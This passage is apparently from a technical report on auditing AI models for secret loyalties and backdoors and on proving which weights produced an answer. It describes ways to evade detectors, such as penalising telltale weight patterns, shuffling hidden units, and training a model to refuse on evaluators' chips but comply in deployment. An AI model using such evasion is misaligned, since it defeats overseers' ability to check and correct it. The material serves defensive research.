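Chauvin and colleagues can detect one step of fine-tuning by tracking log probabilities, yet these audits missed a whole training run. The two results are compatible because a change detector uses records from a clean reference to check whether anything has changed, while an auditor without a clean reference has to judge whether something harmful is present. A secret trigger hides the harmful behaviour, but planting it still changes the weights, which slightly shifts the probabilities of ordinary answers.

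Lamerton and Roger measured this shift in ordinary conversations. The KL divergence, a standard measure of how far two models' probabilities differ, was 0.0043 per token for the 7-billion-weight model. This difference is small, but it accumulates over many tokens. By a rough calculation, an ideal test with access to both models' probabilities would need about 2,000 tokens to detect the change 99% of the time, with a 5% false-alarm rate. A real detector wouldn't have the altered model's probabilities in advance, so it would need more. Lamerton and Roger had also fine-tuned the model with LoRA, and log probability tracking detects LoRA changes poorly.

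No published study seems to have run a change detector on a secretly loyal model. The evidence from ordinary backdoors is mixed. The backdoored GPT-2 in *Trust from afar* passed ordinary challenges, but Bai and colleagues detected nearly all of their backdoored models using sensitive prompts. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) compares the meaning of a model's answers with that of a safe baseline, and adds questions with known answers. It reports 92.5% accuracy on a backdoored model with no false positives. If half the test cases were clean, the method missed 15% of the rest. Because it compares meanings, it would probably detect a backdoor only after something had triggered it.

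### Tampering before the baseline

If somebody plants a loyalty in a model before the overseers evaluate it, the intended model is already loyal, because it is the model they evaluated. Its hash will match, it will answer every challenge correctly, and border inputs will show no change. The change detectors would raise an alarm if an honest engineer later removed the loyalty.

Overseers can move the baseline earlier by keeping a copy of the model from each stage of training and comparing it with the one before. This shortens the period in which tampering would go unnoticed but doesn't eliminate it. Lamerton and Roger cite research showing that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor during pre-training in models with up to 13 billion weights. A base model can therefore be compromised before anyone has a clean copy to compare it with.

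### Reading a backdoor from the change in weights

When a suspect model was fine-tuned from a base model the auditor trusts, the auditor can subtract the base model's weights from the suspect's and look for a backdoor in the difference. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measures how strongly the change in the early layers acts on each token in the vocabulary. This measure is nearly useless by itself, because fine-tuning tends to amplify the same tokens whatever the training data. Khilar therefore looks for tokens that score unusually high compared with their scores in several clean fine-tuned models. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens without running the suspect model.

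An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. When Khilar penalised the telltale pattern during training, the method found neither of the two triggers, and the backdoors worked as well as before. The main results also come from models with only a few hundred million weights. Khilar cites another weight-based detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

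Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, look for the hidden behaviour instead of the trigger. They translate the main directions of change in the weights into lists of words, so a backdoor that makes a model talk about whales should put "whale" near the top of a list. Their best method ranked a telling word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings, but the researchers knew which words to look for. An auditor would have to recognise them without knowing them in advance.

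They also tested two ways to evade detection, and no single detection method withstood both. Training a backdoored model to match its base on ordinary prompts hid the backdoor from comparisons of outputs and internal activity, but not from weight comparison. Shuffling the model's hidden units defeated weight comparison, but the other two still found the backdoor.

*Watch the Weights* (2025) uses similar directions to monitor a model in service, flagging prompts that activate them unusually strongly. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) ranks groups of prompts by how anomalous the model's internal activity is. It ranked the trigger group well above a random baseline in all eight backdoored models tested. In one test, one of the auditor's 518 groups of prompts was about Harry Potter, the trigger topic. This kind of detector can only rank topics that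 the auditor has included.

### Searching without a clean copy

Microsoft announced a scanner for openly published models in February 2026. According to The Hacker News (2026), it looks for three signs of how a trigger affects a model's internal behaviour, so it needs the model's weights but no list of suspected triggers.

An auditor with only text access can try self-feeding, which means sending the model an ordinary message, such as a request for a joke, then sending each answer back as the next message. The conversation drifts towards the fine-tuning data and sometimes hits a trigger. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) tested this on six models. Only 19.2% of starting prompts exposed a backdoor, but trying 20 prompts exposed one in most of the models. These backdoors printed obviously malicious text, whereas an auditor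 could easily read a secretly loyal answer without recognising it.

*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test based on how quickly a model learns. The auditor guesses a hidden behaviour and trains a small share of the model's adjustable weights on blatant examples of it. A model that already has the behaviour learns it faster than a similar model that doesn't. For example, one Qwen model sometimes claims to have run code that it hasn't run. When only 5% of its adjustable weights were trained on that behaviour, it reached 64% of the score that full training gave. For two behaviours it wasn't known to have, the figure was 0%. The auditor doesn't need to know the trigger, but does need a good guess about the behaviour, and nobody has yet tried the method in a realistic audit.

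| Method | What the auditor needs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Khilar | Weights, a clean base and about five clean fine-tuned models | Trigger word found for 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, 0 of 6 clean models flagged |
| *Watch the Weights* | Weights and a clean base | 56–100% of triggered prompts flagged, with at most 1% false alarms |
| Microsoft's scanner, as Khilar reports | Weights | 36 of 41 backdoored models found, no false positives |
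| Hasan and Hossain | Text access and a way to recognise malicious output | Backdoors found in 5 of 6 models, 2 false alarms |
| Kane and colleagues | Ability to fine-tune, a guess at the behaviour and a comparison model | All 5 purpose-built models separated from their controls |

The researchers measured these rates on backdoors they knew about, so the rates may be much worse against someone who has studied the detector. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on a programme that a US intelligence research agency started in 2020 to find such backdoors. Weight analysis worked best on small models with reference sets and degraded badly on large ones. Working backwards to find the trigger was arguably the most successful approach, but large language models have too many possible inputs for it to be feasible. The programme also found triggers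 that nobody had planted, so a detector may find a genuine weakness in a model that no one has tampered with.

### Catching the backdoor in use

A tamperer eventually has to use the backdoor, which gives whoever runs the model another chance to notice it. Wen, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *SpecGuard*, take advantage of speculative decoding, a common way to speed up language models. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the main model accepts or rejects each one. The chance of acceptance is

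$$\alpha = \sum_x \min\{p(x), q(x)\}$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the main and draft models' probabilities for token $x$. Suppose the draft gives "yes" 90% and "no" 10%, and the main model gives them 80% and 20%. The acceptance rate is 90%. If a trigger makes the main model say "no" 99% of the time, the rate falls to 11%. The operator only has to log decisions that the servers already make.

The draft model has to be free of the backdoor, and the change in behaviour has to be large. Wen and colleagues prove that a successful backdoor lowers acceptance by at least

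$$\delta - 2d$$

where $\delta$ is how far the backdoor shifts the main model's probabilities, and $d$ is how far the two models normally differ. If $d$ is 0.2, the proof guarantees a drop only when $\delta$ is above 0.4. A fixed malicious reply would easily exceed that, but a slight bias towards one politician might not. An alarm also applies to a single request, so silence doesn't establish that the model is clean.

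### Controlling the training record

Overseers may find a backdoor and still be unable to remove it. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, and Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a trainer can rebuild any network so that further training by gradient descent, the usual method, leaves the network unchanged. Overseers therefore have good reason to both control how a model is made and inspect the result.

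In the bank's case, the company could prove that it ran the agreed training program on the agreed data. The proof would also have to cover the random numbers, since the Fourier backdoor tampers only with these. The bank could supply the numbers itself, or several independent servers could generate them jointly. Such proofs take much more computing than the training, and they help only if the bank can specify exactly how to train the model, which a bank that hires the company for its expertise can't do.

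Overseers of a language model can at least require the developer to keep the training data, the code, the random seeds and copies of the model from each stage. Somebody outside the training team should hold these records, because an insider who could poison the data might also edit them. Publishing a hash of each record as training proceeds would expose later edits, but not data that was already poisoned when the developer recorded it.

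## Proofs that a given answer came from given weights

In a proof of computation, the provider publishes a commitment to a set of weights, such as a hash, and then supplies evidence for each answer that those weights produced it from the given prompt. Training records can show where the weights came from, but they don't connect those weights to any answer. With secret challenges, overseers who get the right answer still have to assume that the same model answers everyone else. A proof of computation removes that assumption because ordinary answers need the same evidence as test answers, so the provider gains nothing by recognising a challenge or switching models during an audit.

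The evidence can be a signature from the hardware, a mathematical proof, or enough detail for somebody else to repeat part of the calculation.

### Attestation by trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area of memory, called a trusted execution environment, which even the machine's owner can't read or alter. The processor also holds a signing key that its manufacturer vouches for, and uses it to sign a report on what is running in the sealed area. Cai and colleagues describe how a provider could serve a language model this way, using an Intel or AMD processor paired with an Nvidia graphics chip:

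1. As the machine starts, the processor measures the software by hashing the core of the operating system and its startup settings. The startup software then checks the disk, and the serving program checks the hash of the weights.
2. The serving program creates its own key pair inside the sealed area, and the processor signs a report of the measurement.
3. The client checks the signature, compares the measurement with the expected value, and confirms that its encrypted connection ends at the program with that key.

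Without the last check, a provider could show the client a genuine report from one machine while another machine answered. The serving program also has to be public, because otherwise a provider could attest to a program that forwards every request to a cheaper model. The weights can stay private, but then the client learns only that a model's name always goes with the same hash. That is enough if the overseers recorded the hash when they evaluated the model.

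Cai and colleagues measured how much the trusted environment slowed Llama-3-8B on one Nvidia H100 chip. With 64 requests at once, output fell from 971 to 943 tokens a second, or about 3%. With a single request, it fell from 117 to 99, or 15%. Providers usually serve many requests at once and charge by the token, so the first figure matters more to them. The slowdown may be different for a large model spread over many chips.

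The client has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that this means trusting the manufacturer's keys, firmware and defences against attacks that infer secrets from a chip's physical behaviour. Song also notes that the approach doesn't extend to Google's TPU chips, which Anthropic was using for some of its Claude traffic in 2025.

A large model may not fit in the sealed area. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that instead runs the model on ordinary chips and sends the client hashes of the intermediate results between blocks of layers. The client later picks some blocks, and trusted hardware recomputes them using the private weights. If the provider falsified one block in 20 and the client checks five at random, the chance of catching it is 25% for one answer and 94% over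 ten answers. The system assumes that the provider has published the hash of a base model that the client already trusts.

### Checking a calculation without repeating it

A cryptographic proof doesn't need a trusted chip. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, writes the claim that the provider has to prove as

$$y = F(W, x, r)$$

where $y$ is the answer, $F$ is the calculation, $W$ is the committed set of weights, $x$ is the prompt, and $r$ is a seed that fixes the random draws. A zero-knowledge proof establishes this without revealing $W$.

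Checking such a proof can take far less work than running the model. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying tables of numbers, and a checker can test a claimed product $C$ of two tables $A$ and $B$ by picking a random list of numbers $v$ and comparing two results:

$$A(Bv) = Cv$$

Suppose $A$ has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), $B$ has the rows (2, 0) and (1, 2), and the provider says that their product $AB$ has the rows (4, 4) and (10, 8). If the checker picks $v = (1, 5)$, then $A(Bv)$ and the claimed product times $v$ both equal (24, 50). If the provider had changed the 8 to a 9, the claimed product times $v$ would be (24, 55) and the check would fail. For tables with 4,096 rows and columns, computing the product by the usual method takes about 69 billion multiplications, while the check takes about 50 million.

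If the provider knew $v$ in advance, it could change the second row to (15, 7), and the errors would cancel. Proof systems therefore derive their random numbers from a hash of what the provider has already committed to. They also use more elaborate checks, so the client never has to read the tables.

### How long the proofs take

Solberg cites a 2024 system that needed just under 15 minutes per inference for models with up to 13 billion weights. Several faster systems appeared in 2026. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) proves every token of answers from two small models. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, a prototype that handles a much larger model.

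| System | Model | Proving speed | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProve, by Gailly and colleagues | GPT-2 | 174 tokens a minute | Yes |
| DeepProve, by Gailly and colleagues | Gemma 3 | 86 tokens a minute | Yes |
| Sable, by Solberg | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | No |
| FlashProve, as Solberg reports | Llama 4 Maverick, with 401 billion weights | About 111 tokens a second | Yes |

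FlashProve's speed figure for one H100 counts all the tokens the model reads, in batches of 24 texts with 1,024 tokens each. By default, FlashProve certifies only the next token after each text, so a batch takes nearly four minutes and certifies only 24 tokens. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. According to Solberg, FlashProve also doesn't check random sampling, and it accepts a reply that the provider has cut short as valid.

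Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports a 70- to 95-fold overhead for FlashProve. A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as the calculation it covers and costs about 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request. These overheads are too high for a busy service to prove every answer, but overseers could ask for proofs of a random sample after the provider has sent the answers. Proving one answer in a thousand would add roughly 4% to 10% to the computing bill. A provider that sent one request in ten to a cheaper model would have a 95% chance of being caught within 29 proofs, however good it was at recognising tests.

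### The model has to change to fit the proof

Ordinary serving software uses floating-point arithmetic, whose rounding varies with the chip and the batch. A proof needs a calculation with exactly one correct result, so Sable and FlashProve replace the model with a version that uses only whole numbers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B agreed with the original on the most probable next token at 86.3% of positions in a test text. FlashProve's version differed from its original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

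These differences may have little effect on answer quality. Sable's versions of two Qwen3 models scored within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. But the whole-number version is a quantised copy, so overseers who evaluated the original would have to evaluate the copy too. The provider would also have to serve the copy to the public, since the proofs would otherwise apply to a model that nobody uses.

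Each of Sable's proofs leaks a little information about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a private model. The proofs therefore suit models with published weights.

Song proposes leaving the serving software as it is and allowing for rounding. The provider commits to a record of the whole calculation, then proves that randomly chosen pieces of it are correct within a set tolerance. If half of the pieces were wrong, ten samples would miss the problem about once in a thousand attempts. Song's default setting uses 105 samples for each of three kinds of check, because a dishonest provider could keep generating proofs until one passed. Even after $2^{64}$ attempts, its chance of success would be below one in a trillion. In a less strict setting, a proof for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, took 450 seconds.

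By default, the guarantee applies only when at least half of the work is wrong, so a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and still pass. Song chose this limit to catch providers that cut costs by routing requests to a cheaper model, which makes nearly all of the work wrong. The limit protects much less against tampering, because a provider could run the correct model, change a few words, such as the name of a recommended drug, and stay far below it. Lowering the limit to 10% would make a proof take about 6.6 times as much computation.

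### Recomputing the answer

An auditor who has a copy of the weights can check an answer by running the model again. Answers normally vary because tokens are drawn at random, but a shared seed fixes the draws. Suppose a model chooses "yes" whenever the next random number is below its probability of "yes", and that number is 0.58. A reference model that gives "yes" a probability of 60% will choose it, whereas a quantised copy that gives it 57% will choose something else. The two disagree only when the number falls between 0.57 and 0.60, but disagreements accumulate over hundreds of tokens.

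*DiFR* (2025) presents a method of this kind called Token-DiFR, which measures how far each token is from the one the reference model would have produced with the same seed. It separated 4-bit copies from the original almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.999, within 300 tokens of output. It also detected sampling errors and simulated bugs, so a provider could use it to look for faults like those Anthropic had in 2025. A variant, Activation-DiFR, needs only two tokens, but the provider must also send a compressed record of the model's internal numbers.

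*TOPLOC* similarly stores a compact summary of the model's internal numbers, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. In its tests, it detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms.

As Song points out, these methods work when the checker has the weights, the full prompt and the seed, which customers of a closed model never have. The developer could give all three to an auditor it trusts, but everyone else would then have to trust the auditor.

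### SVIP's secret

Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SVIP*, designed a cheaper check for marketplaces where individuals and small companies rent out computing power. It works only for models with published weights. The marketplace platform gives each user a secret string of bits and gives the provider an encoded version of it. The check then has three steps:

1. The provider runs the requested model on the user's prompt and takes the hidden states from its last layer.
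2. A small network combines these with the encoded secret and compresses the result to about a thousand numbers, which the provider returns with the answer.
3. The user's software calculates a label from the prompt and the secret, and checks whether a second small network can recover that label from the provider's numbers.

The platform trains the networks so that this works only with hidden states from the requested model. The secret keeps the provider from calculating the label on its own. In a version with no secret, a provider could find numbers that passed 99.9% of the time without running any language model.

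Across five requested models of 13 to 70 billion weights, the check wrongly flagged an honest provider 3.49% of the time on average and accepted a substitute less than 3% of the time. Each check took under a hundredth of a second. All six substitutes were smaller models, so the check may do worse on a lightly altered copy of the requested model. It also uses hidden states from the prompt, not the answer, so a provider might be able to run the requested model on the prompt and have a cheaper one write the answer.

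Users have to trust the platform, which creates the secrets and trains the networks. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) adds that a provider could pose as a user to work out the secrets, so the platform has to keep changing them.

### Opening a few neurons

Anchuri and colleagues' own method needs no platform. The provider commits to its weights in advance, and for each answer it commits to the activation of every neuron, the number that the neuron passes on. The client then picks a random neuron in the output layer and asks the provider to reveal its activation, its incoming weights and the activations that feed it. These have to satisfy

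$$a_j = \phi\left(\sum_i w_{ij} a_i\right)$$

where $a_j$ is the neuron's activation, $w_{ij}$ is the weight on the connection from neuron $i$, and $\phi$ is a fixed function. If the inputs are 2 and 3 with weights 0.5 and 1, the sum is 4, and an activation calculated from any other sum exposes the provider. The client next picks one of the neurons that fed the first, and repeats the check layer by layer until it reaches the prompt.

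Following a path works better than checking scattered neurons, because two models' activations tend to differ mainly in the later layers. Generating a proof takes milliseconds instead of minutes. In experiments on an image classifier and Llama-2-7B, the check never accepted a model that behaved very differently from the committed one.

The method's formal security argument covers only providers that substitute a different model. A provider that tampers with a language model's output in subtler ways can make detection very unlikely, and Anchuri and colleagues leave protection against this as an open problem. Each check also reveals some of the weights and activations.

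| Method | Cost | What the client has to trust | What the provider has to reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted hardware | About 3% of output under load | The chip's manufacturer | The serving program |
| Full zero-knowledge proof | Roughly 70 to 95 times the ordinary computation for FlashProve | Cryptographic assumptions | A commitment to the weights |
| Token-DiFR | A second run of the model | Whoever does the second run | Weights, prompt and seed, to the checker |
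| SVIP | Under 0.01 seconds per prompt | The platform | Compressed hidden states |
| Anchuri and colleagues' path check | Milliseconds per proof | That a cheating provider uses a different model | Some weights and activations |

### One Gemini name, two behaviours

Even a perfect proof about weights may miss what overseers care about. In the forum author's test, for example, one Gemini model complied with 57% of harmful requests through OpenRouter and 12% through Google's own API, with the same prompts, temperature and length limit. Eleven AI models graded the responses.

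The author then used OpenRouter to pin the requests to each of two Google services in turn. By a stricter measure that counts only explicit acceptances, one service complied with 27% of the requests and the other with 2%, although both reported the same dated version of the model. Through OpenRouter, the explicit acceptance rate for that version also fell from 57% to 19% over twelve days.

One author tested one model through one router, with 100 prompts and mostly a single answer to each. Between two runs on OpenRouter, 36 of the 100 decisions changed, although the total stayed at 57. OpenRouter supplied the labels identifying the two services, so the author couldn't confirm which Google system had answered. The test is good evidence that a model's name and version don't determine its behaviour, but it doesn't show how often such differences occur.

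It also can't show whether the weights differed. The author thinks a hidden prompt or policy is a more likely cause than different weights, partly because one service often justified its refusals by citing a numbered rule that wasn't in the author's prompt. Switching off Google's adjustable content filters made almost no difference. If the author is right, both services could have supplied valid proofs for the same weights even though one complied with harmful requests far more often than the other.

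### What a proof of the whole system has to include

To carry an evaluation result over to a particular answer, a proof would have to cover everything that shaped the answer:

- the weights and their numerical precision;
- all the text the model read, including the system prompt and anything that tools returned;
- the sampling settings and the seed;
- any filter or second model that blocked or rewrote the request or the answer;
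- which of the provider's configurations handled the request;
- a fresh number from the client, so the provider can't replay an old answer.

Song's system covers much of this list. It commits the provider to its hidden prompts, templates and sampling rule, and uses numbers from the client to prevent replay. It doesn't cover separate filter models, which would need their own commitments, and it can't establish whether a tool's output was true.

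The write-up of the Gemini test suggests that a provider with trusted hardware could add a hash of the prompt and filters to the signed report. For honest providers, it recommends something simpler, a signed field in every response that names the configuration. Either would have shown a user any difference in how the two Gemini services were set up.

A commitment to a hidden prompt shows only that the prompt hasn't changed since the commitment was made. If the prompt already contained an instruction like the one added to Grok in February 2025, every later answer would still come with a valid proof. The overseers therefore have to read the prompt, or at least run their evaluation with it in place. The client also has to receive the proof and check it against the text on the screen, because a gateway could alter the answer on the way.

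### Valid proofs about bad models

A provider can also use a valid proof to mislead people about a model's quality. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* describes an attack on schemes in which a provider proves that its secret model scores well on an audit dataset. An attacker who chose the training data carefully could certify a model as more than 99% accurate on the audit data even though it was less than 30% accurate on new examples of the same kind. The cryptography worked correctly, but many of these schemes guarantee only how the model behaves on the audit data.

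Small rounding differences between chips create another gap, because they can change a model's answer. A tamperer could try to exploit this by training a model so that refusing and complying are almost tied for a certain trigger prompt. The model might then refuse on the type of chip the overseers used and comply on the type that serves the public, even with identical weights. A proof that tolerates rounding might accept both answers. Sable's whole-number arithmetic would close this gap because it gives the same result on every machine. Attestation would help if the report identified the chip and the overseers had evaluated the model on the same type.

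Proofs of inference don't protect against problems that were in the model before the provider committed to it. If someone planted an undetectable backdoor during training, the proofs would correctly confirm that the backdoored model wrote every answer, including its answers to prompts containing the trigger.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Instead of asking for proofs, outsiders can seek more direct access to the servers. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given some outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and in November OpenAI announced agreements with embedded assessors. If that access extended to production servers, an evaluator could hash the weights there and follow requests through the routing. This would be good evidence about the servers inspected on that day, but the public would have to trust the evaluator, and users still couldn't check their own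 answers. On 2 November, Anthropic wrote that a user today cannot check that a response came from the model the developer names.
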